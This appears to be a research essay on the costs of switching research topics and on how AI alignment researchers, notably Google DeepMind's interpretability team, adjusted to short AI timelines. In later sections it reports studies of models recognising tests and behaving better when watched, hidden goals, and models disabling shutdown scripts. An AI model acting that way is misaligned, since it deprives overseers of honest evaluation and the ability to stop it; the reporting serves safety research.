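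*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more than others later. Established scientists may find switching easier because they have a reputation, students and a working laboratory to support a new project. The early pattern could also arise because low productivity causes switching, as scientists whose work is going badly look for another topic.

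Newcomers may also face a penalty before they have done any work in the new field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studied applications to doctoral programmes, where 15% of applicants were admitted. For an average change of field, the chance of admission fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5% of the usual chance. The penalty seemed to be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, although this difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure. Admissions committees may be right that applicants who change fields are less prepared, or they may find these applicants harder to judge, in which case a letter from a trusted colleague would help.

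### What low citations after a switch mean

If a scientist changes direction and the next three papers attract few citations, the switch may have been a mistake, but there are several other possible explanations.

Scientists who switch topics might have done even worse on their old ones. People often leave a direction because it is running out of good problems, so we can't assume that their earlier success would have continued. Tripodi and colleagues found that, among the roughly 5,000 academics who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more likely to be hits than papers they wrote in the same years on their old topics. The old topics had done best before tenure and then declined. This comparison includes only people who managed to publish on a new topic, which biases it in favor of switching, but it shows that comparing new work with a scientist's past successes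 can be misleading.

Citations also depend on who notices the work. Fewer colleagues know a newcomer's name, and a new kind of result may take longer to find an audience. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews the pivot-penalty research under another title, raises similar concerns. The evaluator praised the data but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result.

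A few large successes can raise the average for scientists who switch topics even when most of them do worse than those who stay. In a hypothetical example, ten scientists stay with a familiar topic and get 15 citations each. Ten others switch, and nine of them get five citations each while one gets 205. The switchers average 25 citations, although nine of the ten get fewer than the scientists who stayed. Real citation counts are also very uneven, and the Howard Hughes scientists had both more successes and more failures. To judge whether switching is worthwhile, we need to know how often it leads to exceptional results as well as what usually happens.

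Citations don't measure all of the value of research. For example, a negative result can save colleagues time, but they are unlikely to cite it much.

The pivot penalty still applies despite these points. Learning a new field takes time, and much of the early work will be worse than an expert's. The researcher in the worked example got nothing during two months of testing, and the first paper after a switch can have low impact. The penalty matters less if people then stay long enough to use what they learned. If the first year after a switch is half as productive as usual, someone who switches every five years loses 10% of their output, while someone who switches every 18 months loses a third.

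A short horizon makes the penalty more important, because there is less time to recover from it. But we can't use the average penalty to decide whether a particular researcher should switch. For that, we would want to know how good their current direction still is, how long the new one takes to learn, and whether they can work with someone who already knows it.

### Urgent research on COVID-19

In early 2020, the pandemic gave scientists in many fields the same reason to change topic. This makes it a better test of switching than ordinary careers, in which people often move because their old work is going badly. Hill, Yin and colleagues found the pivot penalty among scientists who switched to COVID-19 research as well.

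Scientists still chose whether to switch to COVID-19 research, so the pandemic did not make switching random. It also changed how much attention everyone's work received. Hill and Stein mention that the first paper on the structure of the virus's spike protein collected more than 10,000 citations in five years. A scientist from another field could therefore get more citations for a COVID-19 paper than for their usual work, but still fewer than specialists writing about the same disease.

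Haste also seems to have lowered the quality of some of the research. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung et al., 2021) compared clinical papers on COVID-19 with earlier papers from the same journals. The journals accepted the COVID-19 papers much faster, and those papers scored lower on methodological quality.

Time pressure was only one difference. Doctors were treating patients in overcrowded hospitals while they collected data, and nobody could have followed patients for two years when the disease was a few months old. Editors were under pressure to publish anything useful. Some weaker studies may have been worth publishing, because a doctor with no proven treatment can use a small, imperfect study. Such studies do harm when people treat their findings as settled, or when dozens of teams run the same small study and none runs one large enough to answer the question.

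COVID-19 vaccines show that urgent work can be very good. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December, after a trial with tens of thousands of participants. The companies kept the large trial but saved a lot of time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Governments helped by paying for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Few research projects can use money to save time in this way.

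They also built on decades of exploration. Researchers had spent years learning how to deliver messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, into cells without provoking a harmful reaction. Others studying SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had already identified the spike protein as a target and learned how to hold it in the right shape. Tripodi and colleagues cite mRNA vaccines as a breakthrough that followed years of failure or stagnation. A funder who judged the mRNA research by its results in the 1990s might well have stopped it.

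The speed of the vaccine work shows that people can move fast when earlier researchers have left them work they can use. It doesn't show that a deadline can replace slow research. A new field with few tested methods has less to draw on, and its members may have to explore and do the urgent work at the same time.

The vaccine effort did include some exploration. Governments and companies backed several types of vaccine in parallel because they couldn't tell which would succeed. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early trials. Each team could concentrate on one design and move quickly because others were trying the alternatives.

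## What alignment researchers who expect advanced AI soon say and do

Alignment researchers have to guess when their emergency will come, whereas scientists who switched to COVID-19 research could see that theirs had started. In November 2026, several prominent people in and around the alignment field decided that the emergency was closer than they had thought.

### How soon forecasters expect very capable AI

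They were reacting to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself.

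Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It reported that all of the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

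The group's forecasts had moved in both directions over the previous two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) give medians from earlier forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
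|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast timelines clearly got longer during 2025 and shorter during 2026. They may have lengthened in 2025 partly because that year brought no sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a review of that year's progress, alignment researcher Greenblatt (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days. That was faster than the historical 210 days, but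 Greenblatt had thought an even faster pace was possible.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported that the group's timelines had barely changed. By November, Kokotajlo's median time remaining had fallen from about 28 months to less than 14. If research lost all its value when such AI arrived, the earlier horizon calculation would mainly rule out slow tests, even with a forecast this short. It would still favour a two-month test of a direction with a 17% chance of being good, but a six-month test would need a 75% chance, up from 27% in August.

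Other people drew different conclusions from METR's report. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR had studied only the automation of AI research, so its report should not change the minds of people who expect AI to stall on other kinds of work, perhaps because data is hard to collect there.

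A broader group of experts expects advanced AI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost, before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. These experts answered before METR's report. One of their short-range forecasts was that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

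In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, although people who predict next year's benchmarks well may still be wrong about superintelligence.

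People who publish forecasts are also not a random sample of alignment researchers. Someone with a vague timeline who is busy with an experiment has little reason to publish a forecast. Even careful forecasters can be unsure what they think. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) described their medians, then corrected them after thinking harder, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". To find out how timelines affect work, a survey would have to ask the same researchers several times about their forecasts, their projects and how pressed they feel. The months before and after November 2026 would be good periods to compare.

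### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, is the best-documented case of researchers changing direction with short timelines in mind. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out everything a network computes. It gave up that goal to work on problems whose solutions it thought would directly help make advanced AI safe, and on which it could measure progress.

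It illustrated the new approach with work by another company, Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers there compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, which made it act less as if it were in a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

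The researchers did this without understanding most of what was going on inside the model. Their best version of the method needed only one pair of prompts and beat a much more elaborate technique that the field had spent years developing.

The DeepMind team recommends starting a project with a "North Star", such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" they can try on today's models to check their progress toward the North Star. The task can also test how well researchers understand a model. In one example, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

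Researchers can also start from curiosity, but for a limited time. The team tries to get good evidence within two weeks of whether a direction is working. During that time people can follow whatever interests them, though they should stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, the team advises them to try another approach or project, or to extend the time once, with a new limit.

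The team also tries simple methods first. In one study, a model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was treating the shutdown and its unfinished maths problems as conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation. This quick answer was useful but didn't cover every model, since another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction.

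### Why the team changed

Short timelines were one of several reasons. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It thought advanced AI was likely enough within two to five years to give extra weight to work that would help by then. But it said it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because it thinks research goes faster when people can check their progress.

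Disappointing results were another reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many parts, hoping each part would stand for one concept. It judged them mainly by how accurately the parts could be recombined into the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be before the tool was useful. Nanda, who leads the team, admitted learning little in the first half of 2024 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

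The team learned more once it put sparse autoencoders to use. It had predicted that detectors built from them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. However, sparse autoencoders were good for coming up with possible explanations that nobody had thought of. The team therefore reduced its work on them but did not conclude that they were useless.

Models had also begun to behave in ways that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could study this behaviour directly. Many older techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

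It is hard to tell how much timelines contributed. The team said that either its timelines or its belief in quick feedback would be enough to justify some of its approach, so it might have made much the same change without short timelines. In a talk the day after the post, Nanda explained the change without mentioning timelines. The timing isn't evidence that they mattered either, because the team changed course during 2025, when the AI Futures Project's forecasts were getting longer. DeepMind's researchers may have had different forecasts, though. People also often explain a decision afterwards with whichever reasons sound best, and "our method wasn't working" would justify almost any change of direction.

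We also hear mostly about changes that people are willing to defend in public. One commenter thanked Nanda for writing the post because "most people pivot quietly". Researchers who dropped a direction in a panic and regretted it are unlikely to publish an essay about it, and so are those who considered changing but carried on. The DeepMind case therefore shows that experienced researchers made such a change for reasons they could explain, but not how often short timelines lead people to change direction or how well it usually turns out.

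### Whether two weeks is long enough

The team anticipated the objection that it was giving up breakthroughs for quick wins, and conceded this might be true. It said its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and that part of the field should continue such work. But it called the choice "fundamentally a question of explore-exploit" and thought researchers more often persist too long with unproductive work than give up too soon.

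Lucas and Nordgren found the opposite in their experiments, where people undervalued persistence. Both could be right, because the experiments had none of the dead ends that are common in research. A scientist with a good salary and a favourite theory may also find it easier to carry on than a volunteer asked to list uses for peanut butter.

Whether an early check helps depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, ten of them good, and needs 26 weeks to test each one fully. Without an early check, finding all ten takes 2,600 weeks of work. Now suppose the team checks each idea after two weeks and continues only with those that look promising, which include a tenth of the bad ones.

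| Policy | Good ideas found | Weeks of work per good idea |
|---|---|---|
| Test every idea fully | 10 | 260 |
| Two-week check, if half of good ideas look promising by then | 5 | 107 |
| Two-week check, if a tenth of good ideas look promising by then | 1 | 440 |

The two-week check reduces the work spent per good idea if more than about 18% of good ideas look promising by then. The team still loses all the good ideas that take longer, but that loss is easier to accept on a short timeline because there may be no time to finish them anyway.

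DeepMind's rule is less strict than the one in this example. Researchers can continue if they see progress or still have ideas to try, and if one approach fails, they can try another on the same problem. The team also says that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs more time.

The team also describes a successful exception, Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which did the work on recognising tests. The group often explores freely until it understands some odd behaviour. Lindsey finds proxy tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

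### The argument between Ngo and Shah

In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to planning research by its expected impact. Ngo argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. Ngo suggested that if they had considered only plans that could work within ten years, this would have created a "sense of scarcity and tension".

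This objection has two parts. The first is that requiring a plan for impact excludes ideas whose use nobody can yet foresee, which doesn't depend on researchers feeling pressure. The second is that thinking about a deadline puts people in a state of mind that is bad for discovery. The experiments on scarcity give little support to this second part, though they lasted only minutes and didn't involve scientific discovery.

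Ngo also thought that much of the field had given up on solving alignment and was instead doing things like gathering evidence to persuade politicians. Rohin Shah replied that most progress comes from small improvements. He thought methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, so the people working on them hadn't given up.

Ngo then said the broader complaint was aimed mostly at work less principled than pragmatic interpretability. But Ngo still wanted more research that tries to understand something basic about intelligence, and doubted that engineering work would reliably make things better.

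Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's belief that a catastrophe is less likely than not. If the outcome is in doubt, modest improvements should be able to change it. Shah pictured the chance of success as following an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On a standard curve of this kind, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 73% would raise a 2% chance only to 5%. So people who think alignment is almost hopeless have more reason to look for a breakthrough than people who think the outcome is uncertain.

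That argument assumes the improvements are real, which is what Ngo doubted. Neither offered data on how often each kind of research succeeds. Newton and Darwin are a poor guide because we rarely hear about people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also helped create the AI systems that alignment researchers worry about.

### Other criticism and the size of the field

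A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that a focus on measurable tasks will crowd out work aimed at understanding models. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and methods that do so have to compete on the same tasks with simpler ones that don't. According to the essay, researchers will end up continuing the work that scored well, whether or not it explained anything about the model.

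This is a real risk for tasks like detecting lies, where a crude method can do best on today's models but fail on later ones. The DeepMind team gives a similar example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly say they should lie. The risk is smaller for tasks like finding a hidden goal, where researchers have to learn something about the model to succeed.

The team advised on what one more researcher should do, given what everyone else was doing in 2025. It thought too many people favoured curiosity-driven work, but admitted it was hard to tell whether too many were working on full reverse-engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability. In a field this small, a well-known team could persuade so many people to switch that its advice would no longer be correct.

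That hasn't obviously happened. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, reported that Nanda already thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Yet later posts that link to the DeepMind piece include *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after it, and *AlgZoo*, which presents a set of very small models that nobody had yet interpreted. The researcher David Bau responded with the essay *In Defense of Curiosity*. The DeepMind team described reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not want that work to stop.

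### Planning for the short case

In early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what researchers would do if very capable AI arrived the following year, in a post titled *What's the short timeline plan?* Mowshowitz was blunter in November 2026, writing that a plan which needs more time than the short forecasts allow is not a good plan.

The best reason to plan this way is that a team caught unprepared by short timelines would have no time to recover. A team with one year, unlike a team with ten, can't spend a year on a method that fails. It has to rely on methods that already work, so it needs to know which ones those are and who will apply them.

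But Mowshowitz added that a plan is also bad if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. A field could meet both conditions by having some people prepare existing methods while others explore. That is harder for a single researcher, who may do better with a project that produces something useful at six months and can continue for three years.

### Leaving unfinished work for AI to continue

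Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow theoretical research is still worth doing even if humans won't have time to finish it. If AI systems soon do alignment research themselves, people can direct them to continue promising lines of work. They can do this better if researchers have already partly worked out a direction. Without that earlier work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. This applies especially to theoretical work such as decision theory, which humans might need decades to make practical.

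If Nesov is right, a half-finished test keeps some of its value, whereas the earlier worked example assumed it was worth nothing. Suppose a month of familiar work yields one unit of useful results, and a month of theory yields five if AI systems later continue it and nothing otherwise. Theory is the better choice if there is a more than 20% chance that they continue it.

People who replied to Nesov gave several reasons why that chance might be low:

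- AI companies control most of the computing power, and their leaders may not spend it on a direction they don't respect. One commenter thought this less of a problem, because outsiders can use publicly available models.
- A company might stop selling access to its best models, and if progress is fast, being three months behind could be a large handicap.
- The AI may not be trustworthy enough to do the work.
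- The human research may point in the wrong direction, in which case passing it on could do harm.

One critic guessed that short timelines still make long-range research about ten times less useful, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before. That may well be true of some of them, but their motive doesn't make the argument wrong. METR's report makes part of the argument more plausible than it was in 2025, since AI now seems to contribute a great deal to research at one company. But that research is mostly about making AI more capable, and checking whether a model has improved is often easier than checking whether a theory of alignment is correct.

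Researchers who accept Nesov's argument should also write down what they tried, why it failed and how someone could recognise a correct answer, even if this leaves less time for new results. One reply suggested putting off projects that need a lot of programming until AI makes programming much easier. A researcher following this plan could reasonably start many lines of work and finish few of them, though anyone judging by the number of papers would see this as switching projects without making progress.

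### Where effort counts most

DeepMind's team gave extra weight to short timelines partly because it thought those were the most important cases to influence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, examines that claim by comparing three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Some people argue that work matters most in the earliest case, because the risk of AI taking over is higher and fewer people will be working to prevent it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that with more time the field can train people, raise money and improve its understanding. It also argues that the benefit of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would then be, and estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very rapid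 progress could leave a few people with extreme power.

To decide what to work on, a researcher can multiply three numbers for each case:

priority = chance of the case × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case and by one point in the 2035 case, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 case. If the 2027 case has a 20% chance and the 2035 case has a 40% chance, the priorities are 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.40 and 0.4 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.56, so the researcher should concentrate on 2035. If new evidence changes the chances to 50% and 25%, the priorities become 1.00 and 0.35, and the researcher should concentrate on 2027 instead.

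Despite its title, the note mostly supports alignment researchers who focus on short timelines. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work on takeover risk immediately probably have more influence if advanced AI arrives early. Its doubts apply more to funders, who would struggle to spend large sums well in a year, and to people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover. A student who needs three years of training is also in a different position from an expert who can start now.

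The estimates depend on guesses about things like which country will lead in AI in 2035, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The structure of the argument is more useful, because it separates how likely a case is from how much someone can do about it. It also shows how a researcher who recalculates after every forecast could keep changing projects and incur the pivot penalty each time.

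### Emergencies in which nobody knows what to do

A person who believes there is an emergency may skip sleep, drop hobbies and stop reading anything unrelated. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, argues that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people understand what would help. For example, skipping sleep may help in an emergency that will be over in five hours, but it will do harm in one that lasts a year.

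The second condition matters more to Salamon. A homeowner who must make a mortgage payment or lose the house knows exactly what to do, and can sensibly take an exhausting job to get the money. Alignment researchers have a much poorer "map", since they disagree about which work would help at all. Salamon thinks people who don't know which skill or project they will need should keep the abilities that are useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, practice at finishing projects and enough energy to take an interest in something new.

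Salamon saw people in AI safety burn themselves out more often than seemed sensible, sometimes over work as uncertain in value as a random internship, and heard from others who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. These are one person's observations, and Salamon calls parts of the essay hard-to-justify opinion. But they suggest that feeling short of time could reduce exploration even when a researcher has plenty of time to choose a project, because a tired person with no outside interests has fewer unusual ideas to choose from.

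One commenter described being attracted to emergencies because they remove uncertainty. When there is a fire, all that matters is putting it out. Relief from uncertainty could lead a researcher to treat the first plausible project as the only possible one, as Kruglanski and Webster's theory would predict.

Someone with a better map than Salamon's could reasonably give up more. DeepMind's method is partly meant to improve the map, because a proxy task can show within weeks that an approach doesn't work. The team also chose new problems that used its existing skills, such as working with a model's internal activity, so changing direction should be easier.

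In 2022, Salamon applied the advice even to a five-year timescale. With 14 months left, the benefits of developing some general abilities would come too late to justify the effort. A researcher probably shouldn't spend nine of those months learning a new branch of mathematics in case it becomes useful. But they would still need to sleep, and reading outside their project for an afternoon a week would take only about a tenth of their working time.
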